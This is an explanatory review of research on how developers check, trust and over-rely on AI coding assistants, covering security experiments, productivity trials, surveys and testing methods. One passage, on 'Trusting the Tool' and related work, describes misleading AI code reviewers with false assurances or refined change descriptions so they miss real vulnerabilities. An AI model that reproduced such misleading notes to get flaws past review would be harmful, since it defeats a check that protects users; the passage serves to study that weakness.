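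The researchers tested whether they could rule out a bug rate more than 10% higher in the assisted group, rather than whether the two groups differed. Drug trials handle side effects in a similar way. The researchers could rule out such an increase for severe bugs per line in functions that compiled (p = 0.04). In functions that also passed a basic set of tests, the assisted group's average was 22% lower, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05 (p = 0.06).

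The result looks less favourable when bugs are counted per function. The assisted students had 2.21 severe bugs per compiling function, compared with 2.09 for the others. They also completed more functions and wrote more lines, so their code contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290. A similar rate of bugs may be acceptable if the extra functions were worth having, but a security team that has to find and fix each bug would have more work.

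### Why the results differed

The tasks probably account for much of the difference between the two experiments. C requires programmers to manage memory by hand, and students make mistakes in it with or without help. Sandoval, who co-wrote *Lost at C*, warns in *Does AI Make You Write Insecure Code?* (2026) that such a high baseline of mistakes can hide a difference between groups. He adds that the result could differ for web software, where injection flaws are more common.

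In most of Perry and colleagues' tasks, by contrast, security depended on choosing a suitable library or method. People without an assistant had to look one up, and could find safer advice while searching. The assistant used some libraries whose own documentation warns that they are insecure, but a participant who copied the code might never open that documentation. The C task was the one on which Perry and colleagues found no large difference in security, which fits this explanation.

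The tools differed as well. A participant who asks for a whole function and pastes it in leaves the choice of method to the model. The assistant in *Lost at C* offered at most 64 tokens at a time, so students could judge the code in small pieces, and they had two weeks and a set of ready-made tests. Model quality is a less likely explanation, since the experiment with the worse outcome used the more capable model. That model's quality could have contributed only indirectly, by producing complete answers that led people to delegate more.

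Neither experiment was large. The unassisted group in the study by Perry and colleagues had 14 people, so one person's answer moved that group's result by seven percentage points. The two main findings are also less contradictory than they seem, because one is about the share of people who wrote an insecure answer and the other is about bugs per line.

Asare, Asokan and Nagappan (2023), in *A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot*, had 25 participants solve problems with and without Copilot. Those with access to it wrote more secure solutions to the harder problem, but access made no difference on the easier one. The sample is too small to establish a benefit, but the result is another reason to doubt that assistants have one general effect on security.

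### How many buggy suggestions did students accept?

*Lost at C* also contains data close to an over-reliance rate for one kind of bug. The shopping-list program must make its own copy of an item's name to store it safely. If it keeps only the memory address of the original, another part of the program may later free that memory, and the list will then use whatever has replaced the name. Sandoval and colleagues searched their logs for suggestions with this bug and counted how many each student accepted.

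They list 24 assisted students, all of whom had the bug in their final code. Together these students received 230 buggy suggestions and accepted 53, or 23%. This rate can make the students look more careful than they were, because the same suggestion could reappear whenever a student stopped typing. One student received 69 buggy suggestions and accepted five. Of the 22 students who received at least one buggy suggestion, 20 accepted at least one.

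Both figures probably overstate how often the whole assisted group accepted the bug, because the list leaves out students who finished without it, including any who rejected every buggy suggestion. Repeated suggestions, however, lower the 23%, because a student who ignores the same suggestion ten times adds ten rejections. The bug first appeared in a suggestion in 17 of the 24 cases, and in the student's own file in the other seven.

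The researchers also traced all 564 security bugs in the assisted group's code, attributing 63% to the students and 36% to accepted suggestions. Since students had written about 60% of the code, the two sources produced bugs at roughly the same rate. More than half of the bugs from suggestions were in code that students had edited after accepting it, changing things such as variable names but leaving the fault in place.

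For comparison, Sandoval and colleagues had the models write the whole program and kept the first version of each function that compiled. They checked five of these programs for security and found 2.02 severe bugs per compiling function, about the same as in either group of students. Five programs is a small sample, but the comparison gives no sign that the students removed many of the model's security bugs.

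### Professionals and password storage

Professional developers have since done no better on security in one demanding test. For *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) hired 44 developers through the website Freelancer. Each had at least a year's experience with Java and completed two tasks, one with Copilot (then running on GPT-4o) and one without AI tools. The researchers varied the order and told all participants that they would assess security as well as function.

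Both tasks required a security library, which is ready-made code for functions such as encryption. In one, developers had to open an encrypted connection to a server. All 44 succeeded, in 14 minutes on average with Copilot and 26 without. In the other, they had to use OAuth, a system that lets a program read someone's data without learning their password, to get the number of unread messages in a Gmail account. Of the 22 developers with Copilot, 20 produced working code, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

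None of the programs the researchers checked was fully secure, with or without Copilot. In the connection task, no one added a check that the certificate belonged to the server they meant to reach, so an attacker with a different valid certificate could intercept the traffic. Eighteen developers with Copilot and 19 without it allowed outdated encryption standards. A few kinds of mistake were slightly less common with Copilot, but the differences were not statistically significant.

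Whether this counts as over-reliance depends on the definition. Developers kept a great deal of insecure code that Copilot had helped them write, but Copilot did little harm compared with working alone, since the unassisted programs had nearly all the same flaws. Because nobody in either group met the security standard, pass rates can't show whether one group came closer to it. Counts of individual mistakes are more informative, and they hardly differed between the groups.

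The developers' confidence didn't differ much either. After each task, they rated their agreement with the statement that they had solved it securely. The published percentages work out to 31 of 44 ratings in agreement, both with and without Copilot. Developers with Copilot were a little less likely to say that their code was insecure (three ratings against eight), but the researchers found no statistically significant effect. In the study by Perry and colleagues, assisted participants were more confident than the others, whereas these professionals were overconfident even without the assistant.

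The developers also rarely asked Copilot about security. Seven mentioned security in their requests, but five of those had copied the wording from the task description. One of the other two asked Copilot to review working OAuth code, received advice about storing credentials safely, and finished the task without following that advice.

Mousavi and colleagues later reopened 38 of the conversations and asked Copilot to improve the code according to good security practice. It corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated encryption and 42% of the missing server checks, but it overlooked several of the OAuth flaws. Many of the mistakes in the connection task therefore remained because nobody had asked Copilot to review the code.

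Asking for security seems to have had more effect in an experiment on password storage. In *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Naiakshina, Speckels and colleagues (2026) studied 21 computer science students in a laboratory and 80 freelance developers online. Participants wrote code to register new users under one of four conditions: no special instructions, AI assistance, instructions to store passwords securely, or AI assistance and security instructions together. Many relied on generated code and put convenience before security, but explicit security instructions moved them towards secure solutions.

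The professionals who worked with Java also knew that security mattered, yet none produced a fully secure program. The type of task may explain the difference. The well-known solution for password storage is to store a scrambled form of the password that is slow to reverse by guessing, and a developer who remembers to ask for it is likely to find it. OAuth requires several separate precautions, and a developer can want a secure program without knowing what they are. An instruction to make the program secure can correct neglect, but a developer who doesn't know enough to recognise a flaw may still accept it.

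### Working code without understanding

A developer can also rely on an assistant so heavily that they don't understand code that works. Alakmeh, Anderson and colleagues studied this in *Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (2026), using 21 students and an existing web application of nearly 250 files. The students were first asked to add user registration. For this task, eleven could use ChatGPT with GPT-4o, and ten could use only ordinary web resources. They were then all asked to add a similar login function without outside help. After each task, the students drew a diagram of the relevant parts of the system and answered questions about it.

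Access to ChatGPT made little difference on average. Six of the 11 students who had it finished the first task, compared with four of the ten who didn't. One student in the ChatGPT group and two in the other group finished the second task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the ChatGPT group scored 0.59 for comprehension and the other group scored 0.62.

The researchers then used recordings, chat logs, code and questionnaires to sort the students into three types. Three students were self-sufficient, meaning they could understand, plan and make the change alone. Ten were "understanding-gated", meaning they formed their own plan and checked suggestions against it, but needed help to carry it out. The other eight were "AI-steered" and let the assistant decide what to do next.

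Four of the five AI-steered students who had ChatGPT completed the first task, mostly by following its instructions on where to paste its code. None of the eight AI-steered students completed the second task, and their average comprehension score was 0.36. The understanding-gated students averaged 0.76, but only three of the ten finished the first task. Some of them who had ChatGPT lost time evaluating and debugging its suggestions. In the short term, students who skipped that work were more likely to finish.

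These differences are less striking than they look because the researchers used the students' results to define the types. A good diagram of the system was one sign of an understanding-gated or self-sufficient student, and it also counted toward the comprehension score, so these students could be expected to score well. Three of the eight AI-steered students never had ChatGPT during the experiment, so that label partly describes how someone copes without help. The experiment can't show that reliance caused poor understanding, since weaker programmers may rely on the assistant more.

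Alakmeh and colleagues did not measure how many wrong suggestions the students accepted. An AI-steered student who finished the task had accepted code that worked, which isn't over-reliance. But a student who can't explain how the parts of a system fit together would have trouble noticing when a later suggestion breaks one of them.

### How well do developers judge the help they get?

Two trials by METR provide evidence that developers can misjudge how an assistant affects the time their work takes, even though they could measure it. The trials did not examine the errors developers accepted.

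In the first trial, described in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, a random draw decided whether they could use AI tools. When they could, most chose the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers predicted beforehand that the tools would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated a saving of 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed.

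The size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' mistake in thinking AI sped them up is harder to explain away, because they were reasonably good at telling long tasks from short ones. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, with or without AI.

This finding provides little direct evidence about accepted errors. Developers submitted their code to the projects' usual reviewers, and the researchers note that the changes these projects accepted rarely contained mistakes. But if experienced developers can use a tool for weeks and still misjudge whether it saves time, their impression that they catch its mistakes also needs checking, especially since they may get no feedback when they miss one.

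The first trial is no longer a good guide to whether AI tools slow developers down. METR (2026) reports a second trial that began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial, and 4% less for the 47 new participants. Both confidence intervals include zero.

METR considers even these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had withheld tasks they didn't want to do without it. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The trial therefore lost the people and tasks that AI seemed to help most, which probably makes the measured speed-up too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers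 who ran several coding agents at once struggled to say how long each task had taken.

The developers' reluctance to give up AI doesn't prove that they now judge it correctly or that they over-rely on it. Developers in the first trial also liked tools that were slowing them down. But METR thinks AI tools likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, and if so, refusing to work without them may be sensible.

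### Evidence that developers do check

The same trials contain the best evidence here that developers regularly check output. Developers in the first METR trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's outputs. Most said they made major changes to clean up its code, and in the recordings that Becker and colleagues analysed, developers with access to AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning its output. They were experienced and worked on code that others would review and that they would have to maintain, so they had good reason to be careful.

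Someone can reject many suggestions without being good at spotting the wrong ones, like developer B in the earlier example. Becker and colleagues didn't judge each rejected output, so we can't calculate either reliance rate from their data. But the developers rejected output often, made extensive repairs, and accepted changes that had few faults, so it is implausible that they used whatever the tool gave them.

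Self-reports about how people check code are less reassuring. In the accounts that O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty collected from researchers who program, running the code was far more common than automated tests or review by another person. Running code would expose many errors, but not the insecure signing code in the experiment by Perry and colleagues, which passed its author's tests. Many developers who accept a security flaw may have checked that the code worked without checking that it was secure.

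The evidence from behaviour and from self-report therefore needs separating, and most of the studies contain some of each.

| Study | What the researchers observed | What participants reported |
|---|---|---|
| Perry and colleagues | Security of finished code, outputs copied, screen recordings | Confidence in their answers, trust in the assistant |
| Sandoval and colleagues | Bugs in finished code, suggestions accepted | Programming background |
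| Mousavi and colleagues | Working code, security mistakes, requests to Copilot | Confidence that the code was secure |
| Alakmeh and colleagues | Tasks completed, comprehension, use of ChatGPT | Difficulty, effort and confidence |
| Becker and colleagues | Screen recordings, accepted outputs | Time per task, estimated saving, changes to AI code |
| METR | Which tasks developers completed | Time per task, tasks they held back |

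Even the completion times in the METR trials were self-reported by developers. In the first trial, the researchers could compare the reported times with screen recordings. In the second, the reported times were less reliable when developers worked with several agents at once.

### From students and older models to current agents

Results from students may carry over to professionals better than expected. Sandoval and colleagues cite earlier work that found no difference between students and experienced developers in how they attend to security. The professionals who used Java libraries also missed important precautions, although Mousavi and colleagues had warned them that security would count.

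But the students and the freelancers were both writing code for a study, for a fixed payment, and nobody would ever use it. The developers in the METR trials were working on their own projects, where a mistake could harm real users and the developers' own reputations. Stakes and review may matter more than professional status, and most of the experiments on accepted flaws had neither. Those experiments may therefore overstate how many flaws would reach customers from a team with good review, though perhaps not from a team without it.

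The effect of the models' age on the results is harder to judge. The two early experiments used 2022 models that completed fragments of code, while the later studies of flaws and comprehension mostly used GPT-4o. The early percentages of insecure programs don't apply to current tools, because they depend partly on how many errors the model made. The share of errors that developers catch may have changed less, but it could have risen or fallen.

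Developers may catch fewer errors when they use agents, partly because agents write more code at once. A student could read a 64-token suggestion in a few seconds, but an agent may change many files before the developer sees any of them. Some developers in the second METR trial worked on something else while an agent ran. Developers who do this may see only the result and miss the steps that would have made them suspicious.

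However, an agent can run the tests itself and fix many errors before the developer sees the code. The remaining errors will tend to be ones that ordinary tests don't detect, as most of the security flaws in these experiments were. The security studies may therefore still be a useful guide to what people overlook in an agent's work, even though the models were old and such flaws may now be less common.

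None of these experiments measured how many wrong changes professional developers accept from a current coding agent. It is also becoming harder to compare AI-assisted work with unaided work, because METR found that developers avoided tasks they would have to do without AI. METR is considering experiments that give every developer the same fixed task. If researchers also planted known errors in the agent's changes, they could count how many of those errors developers accept, and nobody would have to work without AI.

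## Why do developers who distrust the output leave it unchecked?

Many developers say they distrust AI-generated code but don't always check it. In October 2025, Sonar, a company that sells code review software, surveyed 1,149 professionals who had used AI at work. Sonar (2026) reported that 96% of them did not fully trust AI-generated code to be correct, but only 48% always checked it before committing it (recording it in the project's history). Distrust alone was therefore not enough to make many of them check every time.

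### What the surveys measured

Part of the gap comes from how Sonar counted. Sonar's *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026) used a five-point scale from "completely disagree" to "completely agree", and both headline figures are based only on the share who completely agreed. Only 4% completely agreed that they trusted AI code to be functionally correct, so the headline 96% includes people who somewhat agreed. When asked whether they always check the code, 48% completely agreed, another 27% somewhat agreed, and 14% disagreed.

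At least 48% of the respondents therefore didn't fully trust AI code and didn't say that they always check it. But many of them may check nearly everything. The headline of ITPro's *So much for 'trust but verify'* reported that nearly half of developers don't check AI code, which the answers don't support. It also presented extra effort as the reason that 38% gave for not checking, but those 38% were answering a separate question about whether AI code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code.

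Sonar benefits if companies worry about unchecked code. Its report states that users of its own product saw better effects on code quality and defects, and credits systematic verification, but companies that buy such a product may differ from others in many ways. The bigger weakness is that developers count as "not fully trusting" the output even if they doubt it only slightly. A developer who expects one suggestion in 200 to be wrong doesn't fully trust the tool, but may be right to accept some suggestions unchecked.

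In the *Developer Survey 2025* (2025) from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, 46% of respondents distrusted the accuracy of AI tools and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly. These are the site's own figures, and press reports of the trust figure differ. Distrust had risen from 31% the year before, according to Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025), while the share of developers who used AI tools or planned to rose from 76% to 84%. Many developers evidently find a tool useful without trusting it. Among those who used agents, 69% said agents had made them more productive, though 87% of the people who answered a broader question were concerned about agents' accuracy.

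Trust in AI tools also varied by country, from 56% of respondents in India to 28% in the United States and 22% in Germany. Developers in these countries can use many of the same models, so the tools' accuracy probably explains little of the difference. Developers' tasks, experience and way of answering surveys may explain more.

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026) collected 30,903 responses from 169 countries. According to Libnanews' *Developers* (2026), almost half of respondents said they trusted AI when they could easily verify its work, and only 6.6% said they would trust it with important decisions. These answers can't show whether trust has changed since 2025, because they are about trust under particular conditions. Respondents were volunteers, many recruited through Stack Overflow, and may not resemble developers in general.

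The first of those answers is ambiguous, because a developer who trusts output that is easy to verify may verify it each time, or may feel reassured that a check would be easy and skip it. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* quotes Stack Overflow's chief executive, Prashanth Chandrasekar, calling developers' scepticism a "critical safeguard", but sceptical developers catch errors only if they look for them.

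### When is a check worth making?

A check takes time, and most checks find nothing. Whether a check is worth making depends on the probability *p* that the output contains an error, the probability *d* that the check finds the error if there is one, the loss *L* if the error gets through, and the time *c* the check takes. *L* includes only the extra loss from finding the error late, since somebody has to fix it either way.

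Without a check, the expected loss is *pL*. With a check, the developer pays *c* and still misses some errors, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. The check is therefore worth making when

$$p \times d \times L > c$$

Suppose that 5% of an assistant's changes contain an error, reading each change for 15 minutes catches 60% of those errors, and each missed error wastes 10 hours. The reading takes 0.25 hours and saves 0.30 on average, so it is barely worth doing. Small differences in a developer's beliefs, incentives or skill reverse the decision, as the table shows. All the numbers are invented.

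| Situation | *p* | *d* | *L* (hours) | *p* × *d* × *L* | Worth 0.25 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct estimates, developer bears the whole loss | 0.05 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Developer believes errors are rarer | 0.02 | 0.6 | 10 | 0.12 | No |
| Developer bears half the loss | 0.05 | 0.6 | 5 | 0.15 | No |
| Developer is less able to spot the error | 0.05 | 0.4 | 10 | 0.20 | No |

The developer who believes that only 2% of changes contain errors skips the check because that estimate is too low. Telling this developer the true rate should solve the problem. The developer who bears half the loss already knows the true rate, but skips the check because the other half falls on someone else, such as a user or the engineer on call. More information about language models won't change that decision. This developer would check the output if they bore more than 83% of the loss, or if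 the check took less than nine minutes.

Experience can easily leave developers ignorant of *p*. With these numbers, a check finds an error only 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.6). More than half of developers who check 20 changes will find nothing (0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54), and they may reasonably start to think that checking is a waste of time. Developers who keep checking spend a little over eight hours for each 10-hour loss they avoid, but they notice only the time spent because the loss never happens.

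Developers can also misjudge *L*, the average loss per error. Suppose one error in a thousand exposes customers' data and takes 5,000 hours to fix. Such errors add five hours to *L*, but a developer who has never seen one may leave them out. If that lowers their estimate of *L* from ten hours to five, they will skip the check even though they know exactly how often the model makes mistakes.

The type of check matters as much as the decision to make one. Running code rarely exposes security flaws like those in the earlier experiments, so *d* is close to zero for that check. A very suspicious developer who only runs the code will therefore let through nearly as many of these flaws as a trusting one.

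By the same reasoning, it is sometimes right to leave output unchecked. If an error in a throwaway prototype wastes one hour, spending 15 minutes reading the output saves less than two minutes on average. In Sonar's survey, 88% of respondents said their team or company used AI for prototypes and experiments, and 58% said it did so for business-critical software. Because Sonar asked about checking in general, a developer who reads every line of payment code but doesn't check prototypes would count among those who don't always check.

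This model simplifies the decision by treating a check as all or nothing, when a developer can also skim, and by leaving out the time people lose on false alarms. Few developers estimate probabilities before they accept a suggestion, and habit probably decides most cases. But the inequality shows that distrust affects only one of the four quantities, so it isn't strange for a developer to distrust the output and not check it.

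The surveys can't show how much unchecked code is due to ignorance and how much to incentives. In Sonar's survey, 61% agreed that AI often produces code that looks correct but isn't reliable, so most of these developers understand the general problem, though they could still underestimate the risk in a particular change. To separate the two causes, researchers could tell some developers the model's true error rate, make others responsible for fixing any errors they let through, and compare how often each group checks.

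### More code than people can review

Coding agents make it harder to decide whether to check code because they can produce changes faster than people can read them. Respondents to Sonar's survey estimated that AI generated or substantially assisted 42% of the code they committed, up from 6% in 2023. At Uber, agents account for more than 70% of the changes submitted for inclusion in the company's code, according to Libnanews. Changes vary in size, so the share of code that agents write may differ, but developers still have to decide whether to check each change.

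Developers do report more review work. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers for its 2026 report on the profession. The Chinese news site IT之家 reported in *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026) that 58% said they had to spend more time reviewing AI output, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it. In Sonar's survey, 38% said AI code took more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 27% said it took less. In the same survey, 95% put at least some effort into reviewing, testing and correcting AI output, and 59% called that effort moderate or substantial.

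These answers are evidence that review has become more work and that developers are doing that work, but not that the load causes them to skip checks. The same developer could do more review and still leave some code unchecked, for example if they spend twice as long on review as before while the amount of code triples.

Sonar also found that developers spent about 24% of the working week on tedious work, regardless of how often they used AI. The company suggests that AI saves developers time drafting code, which they now spend reviewing and debugging it. But the figure compares different people at one time, so it can't show that anyone's time shifted from drafting to reviewing and debugging. People with more tedious work may also use AI more.

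When a developer doesn't have time to check every change, it matters a great deal which ones they check. Suppose an agent produces 20 changes in a day. As before, each has a 5% chance of containing an error, and a 15-minute reading finds 60% of errors. Four changes affect customer payments, where a missed error wastes 40 hours. The other 16 affect internal reports, where a missed error wastes 2.5 hours. The average loss per missed error is still 10 hours.

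Reading all 20 changes takes five hours and saves six on average, a net gain of one hour. Reading only the four payment changes takes one hour and saves 4.8 on average, a net gain of 3.8 hours. The developer should read those four and leave the other 16, because reading each of those takes 15 minutes and saves less than five on average. A developer who reads changes in the order they arrive and stops after an hour will probably miss most of the payment changes.

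Checking output selectively requires knowing where errors are likely or would be harmful. A team usually knows which parts of its software handle money, but it is much less likely to know which kinds of change its agent gets wrong.

### Passing the check to tests and other models

Many developers rely on something other than their own reading to catch mistakes. In interviews with 26 professional developers in six countries, Scholl, Lammert and Betz found support for the "trust laundering" that Baltes and colleagues described. The interviewees trusted layers of verification rather than the AI itself. They first tested whether the code worked, then reviewed how it fitted the software's architecture, and then whether it respected design principles.

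Interviews like these can show how developers reason, and they help explain how someone can report low trust yet accept a lot of code. But 26 interviews can't establish how common the practice is or show whether the developers were right to trust the checks.

That depends on which errors the checks catch. If the error rate is 5%, as before, and the tests catch 80% of errors and never reject correct code, about 1% of the changes that pass are wrong (0.01/0.96). A 15-minute reading would then save less than four minutes on average, so the developer is right to skip it. If the tests catch only 10% of errors, about 4.5% of the passing changes are wrong, and the reading is still worthwhile. In both cases the developer sees the same message that all tests passed, and has to know how good the tests are to interpret it.

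Language models increasingly write the tests too. In Sonar's survey, 75% of respondents said their team or company used AI to generate tests, and 55% said it used AI for code review. A model that misreads a request may make the same mistake in both the code and the tests. For example, a shop might want a discount on orders above £100, and a model might write code that also applies it to orders of exactly £100. If the model then writes a test that expects a discount at £100, the faulty code will pass.

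A different model might catch such a mistake, but models that review code can also accept assurances too easily. *Trusting the Tool* tested models that looked for vulnerabilities with the help of a static analyser, a program that inspects code without running it. The researchers used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions, each a function with a real vulnerability and its repaired version. They gave the models true notes about the code, no notes, or notes with a false claim. Some false claims were assurances that a missing safety check was present, and others were alarms that the check in the repaired version was missing.

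Compared with true notes about the same operations, false assurances that a safety check was present reduced the detection of real vulnerabilities by 11 percentage points for the first model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. False alarms that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy and often improved it. The model responded to false alarms by searching for the check and finding it, but often accepted false assurances without searching.

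True notes raised accuracy by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a confidence interval that included zero. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs, the first model judged 10 pairs correctly without notes and 11 with them. When the researchers turned the notes into a checklist, it judged only five or six correctly, because it was more likely to call a function safe after working through the list.

Telling the models to be careful didn't reliably solve the problem. The most promising wording presented the assurances as claims to verify, but its benefit disappeared when the researchers tried it on new functions. They got better results by having the model compare each note with the code, in a separate request for each note, and then showing it the notes that failed. On 300 new pairs, this raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 percentage points. For a second model, the gain was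 about half as large and could have been due to chance.

The experiment used fabricated assurances, so it doesn't show how often real analysers mislead a model. It also gave the models each function in isolation, whereas an agent in a real project could open other files or run a test. *Trusting the Tool* cites mixed findings from related work. Alexopoulos and colleagues hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from automated reviewers by refining the descriptions attached to code changes, while Thornton found that misleading comments in code had no significant effect on leading models in 100 samples.

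Passing a check to a tool can still be a good decision. A model review takes the developer almost no time, so it is worth using even if it finds few errors. In the study by Mousavi and colleagues, Copilot corrected most of the outdated encryption after the researchers asked it to improve the code. The risk is treating a model's approval as much stronger evidence than it is. If an analyser wrongly reports that a function is safe, a model's review repeats the error, and a developer merges the code because of that review, then the code appears to have passed two checks even though nobody has examined the fault.

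### Does using AI weaken the ability to check?

Even a developer who wants to check a change may lack the skill to do it well. Less skill lowers *d*, because the developer misses more errors, and raises *c*, because the reading takes longer. In the earlier table, lowering *d* from 0.6 to 0.4 was enough to make the check not worth doing. Sonar found that junior developers were more likely than senior ones to say that AI code took extra effort to review, which fits this account. If using an assistant also keeps developers from acquiring the skill, checking could become less worthwhile over time.

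*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested the first part of that process in a randomised trial. The 52 participants used Python regularly, and more than half had at least seven years of coding experience, but none had used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. The researchers gave them two tasks using Trio. One was to write a timer that printed each passing second while other functions ran, and the other was to retrieve records and handle the errors when some were missing.

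Half the participants had a GPT-4o chat assistant that could see their code and, if asked, produce a complete correct solution to both tasks. The other half worked without AI. Everyone had at most 35 minutes and was told to work as fast as they could. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on debugging, reading code and the ideas behind the library. Shen and Tamkin left out code-writing questions because syntax errors would have affected the scores and are easy to correct with a web search.

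The group with AI scored 50% on the quiz, and the group without it scored 67%. The difference was about three-quarters of a standard deviation and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.010). It was largest on the debugging questions, which most resemble the work of checking a model's code. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average, partly because some spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to it.

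Shen and Tamkin attribute the unassisted group's higher scores to encountering errors and resolving them alone, which is plausible and fits the debugging result. The groups also differed slightly at the start. Six people in the unassisted group and three in the assisted group got full marks on a short quiz about this type of programming, though the assisted group was faster on a warm-up task. With 26 people in each group, these differences could account for a little of the gap.

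From screen recordings, the researchers identified six ways in which people used the assistant.

| Pattern | What participants did | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation, then comprehension | Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 24 min | 86% |
| Code with explanations | Asked for code and explanations together | 24 min | 68% |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about concepts | 22 min | 65% |
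| Delegation | Left the coding to the assistant | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Progressive reliance | Did some work at first, then left more and more to the assistant | 22 min | 35% |
| Repeated AI debugging | Used the assistant again and again to find and fix errors | 31 min | 24% |

People who delegated to the assistant finished fastest but learned little. Those who used it for debugging were the slowest and had the lowest scores, so it saved them no useful time or effort. Scores for three of the patterns of use were close to or above the unassisted average, which suggests that how people use an assistant may matter more than whether they use one.

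The comparison between patterns is much weaker evidence than the trial itself. Participants chose how to use the assistant, and confusion about the library may have given some of them both more errors to debug and less understanding. The assisted group had only 26 people across six patterns, averaging about four per pattern. The 86% may therefore reflect the ability of a few people more than the benefits of asking follow-up questions.

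The best-scoring pattern resembles a change that professionals described to Scholl and colleagues, from learning before they build to building first and learning afterwards. If developers go back to understand the code, this change of order may do no harm. But a deadline or the next task may prevent them from going back, and the interviews can't show how often that happens.

The trial also didn't measure over-reliance, because the assistant could solve both tasks correctly and the researchers didn't ask participants to judge faulty code from a model. Someone who scores badly on a debugging quiz will probably miss more errors in generated code that uses the same library, but this is an inference.

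Generalizing from a 35-minute exercise to years of work is a much bigger step. The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure what either group remembered a month later. A developer who delegates the first use of a library to a model might learn the library on the tenth use, when something breaks, or might delegate that repair too. The participants were told to hurry through two exercises, and they lacked the colleagues, code reviews and reasons to learn that people have at work.

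Failing to learn a new skill is also different from losing an old one. The participants had to learn an unfamiliar library, and the study didn't test whether experienced programmers get worse at skills they already have. Shen and Tamkin cite some studies of what happens after people stop using AI. Wu and colleagues found that AI improved people's work on writing tasks while they used it, but not on later tasks they did alone. Wiles and colleagues found that consultants without a technical background lost their new abilities when they lost access to AI. In both cases the help had no lasting benefit, but neither finding shows that people ended up less skilled than they were before.

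A trial over several years would have to keep some developers away from AI for most of that time, and METR had trouble finding people who would give it up even for single tasks. Researchers could compare heavy and light users instead, but weaker programmers may delegate more, so a difference in skill might not be caused by AI use. A more practical design would let everyone use AI, randomly assign some developers to regular work without it, such as finding planted bugs by hand, and test both groups each year on faulty code they had not seen.

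## How can a developer find where a model starts to fail?

A developer can find where a model starts to fail, without seeing inside it, by changing its inputs in a planned way and counting the errors. Suppose a company rents out holiday cottages, and customers type when they want to stay. Its booking program sends the customer's sentence and today's date to a language model, which returns the first and last day of the stay. For "the last two weeks of February", sent on 10 January 2027, the right answer is 15 to 28 February 2027. The example and all its results are invented.

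### Deciding what counts as correct

"The last two weeks of February" can mean the last 14 days or the last two full weeks, Monday to Sunday. In 2027 these are the same dates, because February starts on a Monday and ends on a Sunday. In 2028 the last 14 days run from 16 to 29 February, but the last two full weeks run from 14 to 27 February. The developer needs to choose one reading before anyone can tell whether the model's answer is wrong.

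Suppose the developer chooses the last 14 days. They also decide that a month without a year means the next occurrence of that month, and that the model must choose the earliest range if several fit. If the sentence contradicts itself or leaves out something essential, the model must return the word "ask", and the website will ask the customer for more detail.

These rules will probably change once the developer has read some answers. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, watched nine practitioners write automatic checks for a model that picked out well-known names from tweets. Several changed their criteria as they graded, a pattern the researchers call criteria drift. Two first rejected any answer that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept answers in which most entries were proper nouns. One participant said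 the study's tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria.

On 20 February, a customer of the cottage website might ask for the last two weeks of February. The developer's rules don't settle whether this customer wants the nine days that remain or two weeks next year, and the developer may not think of the question until it comes up. Adding a rule is then sensible, but the developer has to grade the earlier answers again or the error rates won't be comparable. Relaxing a rule because the model keeps breaking it is riskier, since the measured error rate falls without any improvement for customers.

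### Predicting where errors are likely

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) proposed a grid called CheckList to help developers search beyond the inputs that come to mind. Each row is an ability the task requires, such as handling negation, typing mistakes or the order of events. The columns are three types of test. A minimum functionality test uses simple inputs with known answers, an invariance test changes something that shouldn't affect the answer, and a directional test changes something that should move the answer in a known direction.

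Ribeiro and colleagues used the grid to test commercial services from Microsoft, Google and Amazon that judged whether a text was positive or negative. All three failed at least 90% of the time on sentences such as "I thought the plane would be awful, but it wasn't." Those services date from 2019, but the grid can be used with any model.

In an experiment, 18 people with training in language processing spent two hours testing a model that detected duplicate questions. Six worked unaided and found an average of 2.2 significant bugs each. Six had a list of model abilities to test and found 5.5. The other six had both the list and a tool that generated inputs from templates, and they found 6.2. The tool raised the number of inputs per test from about 5 to 198, but the list seems to account for most of the extra bugs. The groups were small and the participants rated the severity of their own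 findings, although another person's ratings gave nearly the same totals.

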